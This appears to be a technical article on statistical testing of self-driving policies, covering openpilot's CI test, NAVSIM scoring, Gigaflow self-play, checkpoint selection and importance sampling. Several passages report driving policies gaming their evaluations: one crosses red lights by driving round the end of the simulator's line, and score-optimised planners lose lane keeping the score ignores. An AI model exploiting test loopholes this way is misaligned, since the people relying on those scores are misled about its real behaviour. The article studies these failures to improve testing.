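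In a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a similar pattern at emergency scenes. Cars had driven into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that these situations are rare "edge cases". If the agency is right, the main problem is a high pᵢ in a situation that city fleets meet regularly, and developers don't need enormous mileage to find it. The letter gives neither the number of incidents nor the distance driven, so it can't be used to estimate rᵢ or pᵢ.

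Most of these failures would not show up in a fleet's crash rate, because a car can block an ambulance without hitting anything. An opinion article on Streetsblog, a transport news site, therefore argues that federal performance standards should test exceptional situations directly. Manufacturers would have to list situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or temporary road layouts, and demonstrate what the car does in each.

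### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that finding and fixing the situations that trigger failures one at a time may stop yielding much improvement before a car is safe enough. Testing soon finds the triggers if a few common ones cause most failures. But if the failures come from a "heavy tail", a very large number of triggers that are each extremely rare, testing keeps turning up new ones, and fixing each one hardly lowers the overall failure rate.

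Suppose two policies each fail once every 10,000 km on average. The first has ten triggers, each of which causes a failure every 100,000 km. The second has 10,000 triggers, each of which causes a failure every 100 million km. A test of a million km produces about 100 failures for either policy. For the first, these almost certainly include all ten triggers, and fixing all ten eliminates the failures. For the second, nearly every failure has a different trigger, so fixing every trigger that appeared reduces the failure rate by only about 1%, to one failure in about 10,100 km.

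Staging known triggers can't solve the second policy's problem, because almost all of its triggers are unknown. A team can tell which kind of policy it has from the proportion of failures whose cause occurred only once in the test. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses that proportion to estimate how much of the failure rate comes from triggers that haven't appeared yet. The proportion is close to zero for the first policy and about 99% for the second. The result depends on how engineers group causes. If they count every failure at a school bus as having the same cause, they may conclude too early that they have seen every trigger.

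The Fail2Drive results only partly support one reply to Koopman, which is that a policy doesn't have to meet a trigger in advance to handle it. A driver who has never seen hay bales across a road still stops for them. If a policy learns to slow down or stop whenever its path isn't clear, thousands of rare triggers become harmless, and testers can check that ability on a sample of new obstacles. In Fail2Drive, the better policies often slowed down for unfamiliar things ahead, but they didn't reliably stop at fully blocked roads, where that ability matters most. Gerstenecker and colleagues themselves say that testing can never fully resolve the problem of rare situations.

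Another reply is that rare failures don't have to disappear, as long as there are few enough failures in total. Human drivers also fail in rare situations, and Waymo's fleet already has far fewer crashes per mile than they do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes a statement Waymo's chief safety officer made when the company announced the school-bus recall, which cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have.

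This is a good answer to the claim that a heavy tail must keep driverless cars more dangerous than people. It is weaker as a forecast, because the rᵢ change when the fleet expands to a city with snow or different roadworks. Triggers that contributed almost nothing to the old total can then make up most of the new one.

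## How a short monitoring suite passes a policy that fails later

A test can include the situation in which a policy fails and still pass the policy, because the test doesn't record the mistake or doesn't count it as a failure. Good criteria can also mislead if a team tests many versions of a policy and keeps the one with the best result. The company comma.ai develops its driver-assistance software, openpilot, in public, so anyone can read how its lane-keeping test determines whether a policy passes.

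### The openpilot test

In December 2023, comma.ai asked outside programmers to extend a test of openpilot in the MetaDrive simulator. The car had to follow a set course for at least a minute without leaving its lane. The test had to fail if "a reasonable user would have disengaged", and pass reliably, at least 20 times in a row. Ideally, a quick version would check every code change, and perhaps a longer one would check the main branch, the shared version of the code. A companion request on openpilot's issue list, dated 12 December, came with a $500 reward for getting the test to run automatically.

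The 20 passes in a row mainly check that the test itself doesn't fail at random. Twenty minutes without a failure rule out only policy failure rates above nine an hour, by the 3/T bound. That bound assumes the minutes are independent, but they would all cover the same course.

A volunteer's solution, openpilot's *CI/Simulator*, ended the run and marked it as a failure when the car left its lane. It also made the run's duration adjustable. The reviewer then set the throttle permanently to zero, and the test still passed because a stationary car never leaves its lane. The volunteer added a check that compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. The test has no other traffic, which the volunteer found "extremely expensive" to simulate.

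The code reproduced in Qodo's *Testing MetaDrive Bridge Integration in OpenPilot* takes the test duration as a setting, here one minute, but overwrites it with 30 seconds. A second file, in Qodo's *Testing Simulation Bridge Integration in OpenPilot*, contains the pass criteria. The test waits until openpilot has been in control for 100 updates, which need not be consecutive, and then waits for the run to end. It fails if the simulator reports any reason for ending other than the time limit. After those 100 updates, the test no longer checks whether openpilot is in control. If openpilot then switched itself off on a straight road, the test would fail only if the simulator ended the run for a reason other than the time limit, such as the car leaving its lane.

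The automatic checks may also have stopped running. Mifrill (2026), in *sim*, proposed a change to the simulator code that also turned a disabled job back on. The job had a comment beside it, "Started to timeout recently". If the job was the simulator test, as seems likely, code changes were going through without that test.

### What pass or fail leaves out

The openpilot test doesn't report how far the car was from the middle of its lane. In the earlier lane-keeping model, the car that never steers back to the middle (a = 1) and the car that corrects itself (a = 0.99) are both still far from the lane line after a minute, so both would pass twenty one-minute runs. If the team recorded each car's distance from the middle at the end of each run, twenty values would be enough to show that the first car typically strays five times as far.

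The team wouldn't need a second policy for comparison. Under the a = 1 policy, the typical offset grows from 71 mm after ten seconds to 173 mm after a minute, while under the a = 0.99 policy it is 35 mm at both times. The simulator already computes the car's position at every step, so recording it takes almost no extra computation.

### Deviations that don't last long enough

Some tests count a deviation only if it persists. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact lane-keeping rule in NAVSIM v2. A timer runs while the car is more than 0.5 m from the centre line and resets to zero as soon as the car is back within 0.5 m. The timer pauses in intersections. The car fails when the timer reaches two seconds.

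Suppose a car with 0.8 m of margin on either side weaves from one lane line to the other and back every five seconds. On each swing, it is more than 0.5 m from the lane center for about 1.4 seconds, and then the counter returns to zero. The car touches a line every 2.5 seconds but never fails the rule, however long the run lasts.

The rule avoids many false alarms by allowing brief movements, such as when a car moves over for a cyclist. It would also catch slow drift in a long run. A car that drifts 1 cm a second from the middle of its lane would fail after 52 seconds, while still 28 cm from the line. But NAVSIM's four-second plans end long before that.

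A test suite can measure a behaviour without counting it in the score. NAVSIM's original score, version 1, checks whether the car drives against the traffic but gives that check a weight of zero. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical on everything the score does count. In each pair, one plan followed the route and the other went the wrong way, for an average of 8.8 m. The average scores of the two groups differed by 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 100.

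The comfort check has the opposite problem, because it counts towards the score but almost never fails. It failed in 410 of 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14%. One of its six parts can't fail, because it limits sideways acceleration and the simplified car model always outputs zero for it.

### Averages and single laps

An average can make frequent failures look negligible. In a well-known early example, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network at the chip maker NVIDIA to steer from camera images, and tested it in simulation on about three hours of recorded routes. Whenever the car was more than 1 m off centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back in the middle. The researchers assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds and calculated

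autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds / elapsed time) × 100%

By this formula, a car that needs a person to take over every minute is 90% autonomous. A car that needs this every ten minutes scores 99%, and one that needs it every hour scores 99.8%. The last two scores differ by less than one percentage point, although one car fails six times as often as the other. At 99%, a person would have had to take over 18 times in the three hours of test routes. The formula measures how much of the time a person can leave the steering to the car, which is a reasonable measure for an early prototype, but it doesn't measure what would happen if nobody took over.

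On the road, the same network steered for about 98% of a typical trip, not counting lane changes and turns. If each takeover lasted six seconds, that would mean 12 takeovers an hour. The car also drove 10 miles of a motorway without a takeover, but that rules out only takeover rates higher than about one every 3.3 miles.

A single lap is also weak evidence. Lee (2026), in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles*, tested a controller that steers using a neural network's estimate of the car's position and heading. The car drove at 20 m/s on two simulated tracks, 6,205 m and 3,919 m long, and passed if it completed one lap in the centre lane. A lap takes 310 seconds on the longer track and 196 on the shorter one. One clean lap of the longer track rules out only failure rates above about 35 an hour.

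Lee also added random errors to the position and heading estimates to find how much error the controller could tolerate. On dry road, the car completed the shorter track with errors of up to 2.2% and failed at 2.3%. Locating the limit this precisely would take many laps at each error level, but the paper appears to report only one. If the car left its lane on one lap in three at some error level, it would still pass a one-lap test 67% of the time. Eight laps would include at least one failure 96% of the time.

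The errors are also percentages of the true values, so the position error is zero when the car is exactly in the middle. A camera mounted slightly off centre would cause a constant error, which these laps don't test. Single laps may be enough to measure the accuracy of the vision network, which was Lee's main aim, but they don't show how long the controller can keep a car in its lane.

### Failures without a warning

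A test can also rely on the system's own reports of trouble, for example by counting warnings or requests for the driver to take over. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines how reliable such reports are in cars already on sale. It analyses 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of real driving in 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. These cars have lane-keeping assistance and show the driver whether they currently detect the lane markings.

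Nobody outside the manufacturers can see what the cars' own cameras detect, so the researchers compared the displayed status with the confidence of a second vision system, openpilot's, watching the same road. They added the driver's steering as a third signal and used the agreement between the three to estimate how often the markings were really hard to see.

The display reported a problem in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to see (95% interval 34% to 62%). It reported no problem at any point in half of the periods when openpilot's confidence was low for at least two seconds. A test that counted only the car's own warnings would have missed those periods. It would also have raised many false alarms, because an estimated 70% of the "not detected" reports came when the markings were clear enough.

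For an average of 216 seconds per hour of driving, openpilot's confidence was low but the display still showed the lane as detected. The driver was steering during 78% of these seconds. During the rest, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the following three seconds than when both systems detected the lane. The study doesn't show that the cars left their lanes.

The figures come from driving selected because lane keeping was difficult, so silent seconds should be rarer on ordinary trips. openpilot's confidence can also be wrong. The Honda missed only 10% of the low-confidence periods, which suggests better reporting is possible, although the data include just one Honda model.

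The recordings were one-minute clips, often too short to show how long a problem lasted. On roads with faded markings, 63% of the periods in which a Hyundai reported no lane were still going on when the clip ended.

### Choosing the best of fifty

During training, a team saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and often uses a test to choose between them. Suppose a team has 50 checkpoints, all of which fail once in 10 minutes on average, and tests each with 20 one-minute runs. Each checkpoint has a chance of exp(−2), or 13.5%, of completing all 20 runs without a failure. About seven will pass, and there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will.

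The team picks one of the seven and reports that it drove for 20 minutes without a failure. That is true, but the checkpoint is no better than the other 49. It would fail twice on average in another 20 minutes on new routes.

Choosing the best of 50 checkpoints also makes the 3/T bound of nine failures an hour too optimistic. If all 50 failed 12 times an hour, there would be a 60% chance that at least one passed. To be 95% sure that no checkpoint passes by luck, the team has to replace the 3 with 6.9, which raises the bound to about 21 failures an hour.

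Selection still helps when some checkpoints are better than others. Suppose 5 of the 50 fail only once in 100 minutes. On average, about four of these pass the test, along with six of the 45 worse ones. Choosing at random from the checkpoints that pass, instead of from all 50, raises the chance of getting one of the better five from 10% to 40%. If the chosen checkpoint also passes 20 minutes of new routes, the chance rises to 80%.

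These figures assume that the checkpoints pass or fail independently. Checkpoints from the same training run are often similar, so they may all fail on the same route. If they do, choosing the best one exaggerates its record less.

A fresh test gives an unbiased result because the team has already chosen its policy. The routes and traffic must be new, since repeating a deterministic test only reproduces the pass. The team must also accept the result. If the chosen policy fails and the team tries the other six on the same new routes, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the seven passes, even if each of them fails once every 10 minutes on average.

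Rerunning a failed suite has a similar effect, because the team keeps the best of several results for one policy. With up to three attempts, a policy that fails on average every 10 minutes passes the 20-minute suite 35% of the time instead of 13.5%.

### Training for the score

Developers also use test scores as training targets. Zhu and colleagues compared planners before and after they were optimised for a driving score. ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD learned first from human driving and then through reinforcement learning. TOAD searches for a plan with a higher predicted score without retraining the network.

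The first two columns of results are for single four-second plans on NAVSIM. Lane keeping is the share of those plans that pass the two-second rule. The last two columns show how much optimisation changed the score in four-second closed-loop runs on 288 difficult scenes, with a new plan every half second. In one version of these runs, a controller steers a simulated car along the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moves the car exactly as planned.

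| Planner | NAVSIM score | Lane keeping | Change with controller | Change with playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0% → 80.2% | +21.8 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7% → 83.2% | +15.8 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3% → 85.1% | +13.6 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3% → 82.7% | +18.6 | +15.6 |
| TOAD | 94.8 → 94.9 | 84.9% → 84.0% | +7.3 | +9.3 |

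Lane keeping isn't part of the NAVSIM score in the table, and it got worse in four of the five planners. NoRD avoided this decline, so it isn't inevitable. NoRD started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve, and it can only choose from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving.

Adding the missing behaviour to the score helps only partly. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with version 2 of the score, which includes lane keeping, ReCogDrive-2B's gain shrank from 4.2 points to 1.9. The total still rose even though lane keeping got worse, because improvements in other parts of the score outweighed the decline.

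The closed-loop results show a failure that is not visible in any single plan. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the optimised Qwen-Drive's plans predicted that the car would slow down. But on average, each new plan set a speed 2.2 m/s higher than the previous plan had set for the same moment. The planned speed rose in this way at every replanning step in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with one scene before optimisation. In the main playback comparison, the number of runs in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111, but with the controller it fell from 66 to 27.

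When the car followed its first plan to the end, switching from the controller to playback changed the optimised Qwen-Drive's score by only half a point. The large difference appeared only when the planner kept replanning from the positions and speeds its earlier plans had produced.

Playback is unrealistic because no real car follows a plan exactly, so these results don't show that the optimised planners would drive worse on a road. The controller may smooth out erratic plans before they do any harm, but Zhu and colleagues haven't isolated the cause of the reversal. Still, the reversal means that a higher score under one set of test conditions isn't enough to show that a planner has improved.

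### What a short suite catches

Short suites are good at catching changes that make a policy much worse. A new version that fails once a minute on average has practically no chance of passing a 20-minute suite, and one that fails every five minutes on average has about a 2% chance. If the suite consists of 20 one-minute runs, a team with enough machines can do them all at once and have the result in little more than a minute. Even openpilot's 30-second test can catch a program that doesn't start or steering that turns the wrong way. Because the suite is short enough to run after every code change, the team can usually tell which change caused a failure of this kind.

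Smaller regressions are harder to trace. Suppose a change makes a policy that almost never failed start failing once an hour. The suite has a 28% chance of catching this on the first run, and a 96% chance over ten runs if each uses new routes and traffic. So the failure will probably first appear when the team tests a later, harmless change, and they may blame that change or dismiss the failure as random.

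A longer test on the main branch, like the one comma.ai suggested, reduces this problem. Ten hours of varied driving every night would almost certainly show a failure that happens once an hour, and the team would then need to search only that day's changes.

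## What long simulated runs have measured

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy that a team at Apple tested in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents.

### Three million kilometres in ten-minute drives

Gigaflow runs tens of thousands of simple traffic worlds at once. It gives the policy the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, along with points that mark the lanes and road edges, but produces no camera images. The policy learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy control all the road users. Training covered 1.6 billion km and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

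For the long test, the researchers put 50 copies of the trained policy in each world and set them all to drive cautiously. They removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion used in training, and replaced randomised traffic lights with regular ones. They also gave the policy vehicle sizes with 10 cm added to each side, which leaves some extra clearance. Each copy chose an action 15 times a second, compared with about three times a second in training. Any collision or departure from the road counted as an incident.

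Each simulation ran for at most ten minutes before a reset, so the 17.5 years are the sum of at least 920,000 separate drives, about one of which had an incident. Total exposure was very high, but at the average speed of about 20 km/h (3 million km in 17.5 years), a ten-minute drive covered only about 3.3 km.

Ten minutes may be long enough to test this policy. It chooses each action from the current input alone and doesn't have to estimate its own position, so it has no memory or position estimate that could drift. Ten-minute drives would also reveal a car that wanders in its lane. The a = 1 policy from the lane-keeping model, which never steers back to the middle, would reach the line in about a fifth of them. If even one in a thousand of those cars then crashed, 920,000 drives would include more than 180 crashes.

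But traffic as a whole can change over longer periods. A jam that takes an hour to form would not appear in the test, and a car stuck in a jam wouldn't count as an incident anyway. Cars can get stuck in self-play. In a smaller experiment, the researchers left out a step that selects the most informative training data, and the policy failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't report how many incidents the average is based on. Ten incidents in 30 million km would give a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.3 million km per incident, while 100 incidents in 300 million km would give 2.5 to 3.7 million. Gigaflow simulated 7.2 million km an hour during training. Even with 4.5 times as many decisions per kilometre, it should cover 30 million km in less than a day.

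At such low failure rates, errors in the simulator can outnumber the policy's own. While developing Gigaflow, the researchers repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of their collisions and road departures, and fixed the programming errors they found. Most of the remaining road departures came from tiny gaps between lanes in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide, so in training the researchers counted points within 15 cm of the road surface as on the road. Such corrections are necessary, but a team should settle them before the final count, because reclassifying failures afterwards can lower any failure rate.

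### A smaller version in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system similar to Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu, where they hope to use it in a real car. Their results show what can go wrong when a team uses the same approach with a smaller network and much less training. They didn't repeat Gigaflow's long test, so the results neither confirm nor refute the 3 million km figure. The table compares Gigaflow with the Tartu policy that completed more of its CARLA routes.

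| | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes in the training maps | 136 km, synthetic | 436 km, one real city |
| Longest training episode | 360 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Simulated driving in training | 9,500 years | 57 years |
| Network size (parameters) | 6 million | 0.64 million |
| Route completion on Longest6 | 99% | 67% |
| Driving score on Longest6 | 92 | 23 |

In CARLA, the Tartu policies left their route in 45% of scenarios and got blocked in 17%. They often left the route when stopped vehicles were between the car and its next waypoint. Some blocked cars had pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle, and then neither moved again. Others stopped midway through a tight turn although they had room to finish it.

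None of these would count as incidents in Gigaflow's long test, because the cars neither hit anything nor left the road. Sisask and colleagues judge their policy broadly similar to Gigaflow on collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, despite the very different driving scores.

The short training episodes may have contributed to the standoffs, since an episode of 20 to 40 seconds can't contain a one-minute standoff. The researchers tried to compensate by adding an estimate of future reward at the end of each episode, but the network learned that estimate from equally short episodes. They didn't try longer episodes, and the smaller network, the shorter training and the unfamiliar CARLA maps could explain the failures just as well.

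Sisask and colleagues also watched 110 of the policy's red-light violations. They attribute about 84% to a difference in rules, because CARLA can penalise a car that has already crossed the stop line when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the policy exploited a loophole in the training simulator, which represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalises a car for touching it. The policy had learned to move into the oncoming lane, drive round the end of the line and cross the junction on red.

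The training simulator would not record this as a violation, no matter how long the run lasted. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe it modelled the lights in much the same way.

### Traffic unlike the policy

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare their 3 million km with two figures for human drivers: 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States, and 24,800 km per crash in a study of ride-hailing in San Francisco. These differ by a factor of 33, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as a crash and where people drive. Gigaflow's figure also depends on the other cars, which in the long test were all driven by copies of the same policy, all set to be cautious.

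In the Tartu experiment, each car in training had its own collision penalty, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Pairs in which one car had a penalty below 0.1 made up about a fifth of all pairs but accounted for 49% of collisions, so they were roughly four times as likely to collide as other pairs. The other car's penalty made little difference, which suggests that much of a cautious car's safety comes from other cars being cautious too.

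Copies of a policy can also share habits that people don't have. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. The copies were evidently using some other rule for who goes first, and a human driver on the main road might not follow it.

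There are reasons to expect Gigaflow's policy to cope with other drivers. In training, it met cars that drove aggressively, ran red lights, braked at random or sometimes couldn't see other vehicles. It then beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks without training on any of them. One was Waymax, a simulator that starts from scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The other vehicles in it follow the recorded drivers' paths, and a simple rule controls their speed.

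The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second Waymax scenes, or one every 31 minutes over about 98 hours. The researchers reviewed them all and blamed most on other vehicles' behaviour or on scenes that began with a collision. They considered only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault, a rate of one every 20 hours, compared with one incident in about 153,000 hours of self-play. Even the low end of the 95% interval for that Waymax rate, one every 60 hours, is about 2,500 times the self-play rate.

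The change of drivers explains only part of this increase. Waymax uses imperfect real-world data, and its scoring counts collisions in 0.61% of the original human drives, compared with 0.43% for the policy. A scene can also start just before a conflict, whereas a ten-minute self-play drive includes long quiet stretches.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the other drivers in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They tested each policy on nine-second scenes, once with copies of itself driving the other cars and once with the other cars repeating their recorded human drives. One policy learned by self-play alone. The others were also penalized in training for departing from a model of human driving fitted to between ten minutes and 30 hours of recordings.

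| Human driving used in training | Scenes with a collision, among copies | Among recorded humans | Among recorded humans, policy at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Some of the extra collisions happen because the recorded cars don't react, but the last column counts only collisions that the policy caused. With 30 hours of human data, the policy almost never collided when driving among copies of itself, but it was at fault in a collision about once every 19 minutes when driving among recorded human drivers.

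When the policies drove among recorded humans instead of copies of themselves, the collision rate rose by a factor of 2.7 for the policy trained without human data, 10 for the one with 30 minutes of it and at least 28 for the one with 30 hours, so no fixed correction can convert a self-play collision rate into an estimate for human traffic. Self-play can also give a misleading ranking of policies. The policy without human data and the one with ten minutes of it both collided in 1.0% of scenes among copies, but in 2.7% and 3.9% among recorded humans.

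*SPACeR* (2025), which describes another method of keeping self-play close to human driving, also warns that policies trained only for reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), who work for the company Applied Intuition, present a competing simulator in *TerraZero*. They note that Gigaflow's worlds leave out construction zones, clusters of crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians, so the figure of 3 million km between incidents gives no information about failures that these would trigger.

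### Hours alone on the road

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) reports that a small imitation policy drove for hours without a collision or any human help, both on its training routes and on new ones. It did so even though compounding errors should make long runs harder for a policy that learns by imitation. The policy had learned from only 3.3 hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot, mostly in 30-second recordings.

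Kieto didn't log the exact hours, the routes or the number of mistakes, and calls the result "a strong observation rather than a measurement". If the runs added up to five hours, the 3/T bound would rule out only collision rates above 0.6 an hour.

The car was also alone on the road, so it could cross into the oncoming lane without hitting anything. A run without collisions may therefore still have included mistakes that would be dangerous in traffic. Kieto saw the policy leave its lane, or even the road, and then steer back. The recordings contained no traffic either, and the autopilot ignored traffic lights and signs while making them.

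Two features of the design help prevent errors from building up. At every step, the policy receives 25 points along the middle of the lane ahead, which the simulator calculates from the car's true position, so its input always shows how far the car has drifted. Its memory covers only the last five frames, a quarter of a second, so anything older can affect its decisions only through the car's state. The result is still evidence that imitation policies don't have to fail within minutes, which is consistent with the worst-case bounds. It is weaker evidence about policies that have to find the lane and their own position from sensors.

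Kieto proposes counting collisions and road departures per kilometre on fixed routes, with several random seeds. A separate recovery test would start the car up to 3 m from the middle of the lane and up to 30° off the lane's direction. To pass, the car would have to come within half a metre of the middle and 5° of the lane's direction within five seconds, and stay there for one second. Kieto hasn't yet run either test. Each recovery trial would take only a few seconds, but it would measure the ability to recover from errors, which a car needs to stay in its lane for hours.

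### Robots that work all day

Robotics companies also publicise long runs. Dyna Robotics has advertised a 24-hour folding run, and Physical Intelligence has advertised day-long runs. These are company claims, and their value depends on what each company counted as a failure and whether anyone stepped in to help the robot.

Suppose a robot folds 600 towels in 24 hours and gets six of them wrong. The company can truthfully report a 99% success rate, or one failure every four hours, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 11 hours. If the robot notices a bad fold and tries again, it loses a little time. If it drops a towel into its own mechanism and a worker has to free it, the robot can't yet run unattended, even if every towel ends up folded.

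Such a report should therefore count bad results, stoppages and human interventions separately. One 24-hour run without a stoppage rules out only rates above one stoppage every eight hours, at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker if the company chose its best run to publicise, just as it is when a team picks the best of many checkpoints.

The log should also record what each intervention reset, because restarting the software clears the policy's memory but leaves worn grippers and dirty cameras as they are.

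### Runs that end without a failure

Many endurance runs end without a failure because the team stops them after a set time. Statisticians call these runs censored, since the team knows only that the failure would have come later.

Suppose a team starts ten runs and stops each one at its first failure or after 24 hours. Four runs fail, after 5, 9, 14 and 20 hours, and the other six reach 24 hours. Averaging only the four failure times gives 12 hours, which is far too pessimistic because it ignores the six successful runs. Counting those six as failures at 24 hours gives 19.2 hours, which is still too low.

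If the failure rate is constant, the correct estimate of the average time between failures is the total hours divided by the number of failures. The ten runs had four failures in 192 hours, so the estimate is 48 hours. With so few failures, the 95% interval is wide, from about 19 to 176 hours. Gigaflow's average is also total driving time divided by failures, and nearly every drive ended at the time limit. Its average of 17.5 years comes from ten-minute drives, so it applies to longer drives only if the failure rate stays the same after the tenth minute.

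To check whether the hazard rises in runs that stop at the first failure, the team can divide the failures in each period by the hours of operation in that period. The following example has 40 runs of up to 24 hours.

| Hours since the start | Runs at the start of the period | Failures | Hours of operation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 40 | 4 | 304 | 0.013 |
| 8–16 | 36 | 6 | 264 | 0.023 |
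| 16–24 | 30 | 10 | 200 | 0.050 |

The failure rate in the last eight hours is almost four times that in the first eight. If the rate were constant, differences this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Eight-hour tests would have produced only the first row, with its reassuring estimate of one failure every 76 hours.

### A test for a rising hazard

If a run continues after each failure, the team can use the Laplace trend test, which needs only the times at which the failures happened. Suppose a run lasts T hours and has n failures, at an average time of m hours after the start. With a constant hazard, each failure is equally likely to come at any moment, so m should be close to T/2. A single failure time has a standard deviation of T/√12, and the average of n of them has a standard deviation of T/√(12n). The test measures how many of these standard deviations separate m from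 T/2:

U = (m − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

A value near zero is consistent with a constant hazard. A large positive value means failures came late in the run, and a large negative value means they came early, for example because of start-up problems.

Suppose a 100-hour run has 10 failures, at an average time of 65 hours. With a constant hazard, the expected average is 50 hours, with a standard deviation of 100/√120, or 9.13 hours. The observed average is 15 hours later than expected, so U is 15/9.13, or 1.64. With a constant hazard, U would be at least this high about 5% of the time, and at least this far from zero in either direction about 10% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the hazard is rising.

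Something may still be building up despite this result, because ten failures are too few to distinguish a rising hazard from a constant one reliably. If the hazard started at zero and rose steadily throughout the 100 hours, the expected average failure time would be 67 hours, close to the 65 in the example. A team would need about 21 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. With 20 failures at the same average time of 65 hours, U would be 2.32, and a constant hazard would produce a value at least that far from zero only about 2% of the time.

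A team with a reliable policy may wait a long time for 21 failures, but it can combine several runs of equal length by measuring each failure time from the start of its own run. Differences between easy and hard routes don't distort this test, because every run contributes as many early hours as late ones. If runs stop at their first failure, however, there are fewer late hours in which to fail, and U tends to be negative even when the hazard is constant. The team should then compare failure rates by period instead.

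The test also assumes that one failure doesn't cause the next. Suppose three of the ten failures in the example came from a single jam around the 90th hour. Counting them as one leaves eight failures with an average time of about 59 hours, and U falls from 1.64 to 0.86.

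## Finding rare failures without driving the full distance

A trend test needs about 21 failures to detect a rising hazard reliably, and a good policy may not fail that many times in years of simulated driving. Some methods produce failures faster by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then correct the failure count for that change. Others search for failures directly or estimate crash rates from near misses.

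The plain method is to run N simulations under ordinary conditions and divide the number of failures by N. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, give its typical relative error as

√((1 − p) / (N · p))

where p is the chance that a run fails. If p is one in a million, an error of 10% takes 100 million runs. At one minute each, that is 190 years of driving.

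### Making dangerous conditions more common

Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

estimate of p = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · Fᵢ, with w(x) = f(x) / g(x)

Here x stands for the random conditions of a run, such as sensor errors or the speeds of other cars. Their probability density is f(x) on the road and g(x) in the test. Fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. If the test makes a condition 1,000 times more common than it is on the road, a failure under that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure.

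Suppose x is a single sensor error with a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations, and the car crashes whenever x is above 4.75. On the road, this happens about once in a million runs. The team instead draws x from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, so about half the runs crash. It then weights each crash by exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75x), so a crash at x = 4.75 counts as 1/79,000 of a crash, and one at x = 5.75 as about a nine-millionth. On average, the weighted results give the correct crash probability, p. The variance of one weighted result is about 5.4p², compared with about 1,000,000p² for a plain run, so estimating p with a standard error of 10% takes 5.4/0.1², or about 540 runs, instead of 100 million.

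In importance sampling, the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. A real drive has thousands of random inputs, and changing the ones that have nothing to do with the failure still adds noise to that product. If a team shifts a sensor error by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of the 1,200 steps in a minute, and those shifts don't affect the failure, it needs exp(1,200 × 0.1²), or about 160,000, times as many runs. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) notes that importance sampling tends to work better when a single bad moment causes the failure than when errors accumulate. The method therefore helps mainly when a team has too little driving, not when its runs are too short.

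### A precise estimate that is wrong

If the test misses one of the ways to fail, importance sampling can give an estimate that is far too low but looks precise. Suppose the car in the example also crashes when x is below −4.5, which happens 3.4 times in a million runs and raises the true crash probability to 4.4 in a million. A team that doesn't know this and samples only around 4.75 will get an estimate of about 1.0 in a million after 540 runs, with an apparent error of 10%. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because x would fall below −4.5 about once in 10²⁰ runs, and that one crash would count as more than 10¹⁴ crashes.

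Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that in a family of such examples the estimate settles near the probability of the known failures alone. The sample gives no sign of the error. Sampling around every region where failures occur corrects it. With half the runs centred on 4.75 and half on −4.5, about 690 runs would estimate the correct probability, 4.4 in a million, to within 10%. But nobody has a complete list of these regions for a neural network in traffic.

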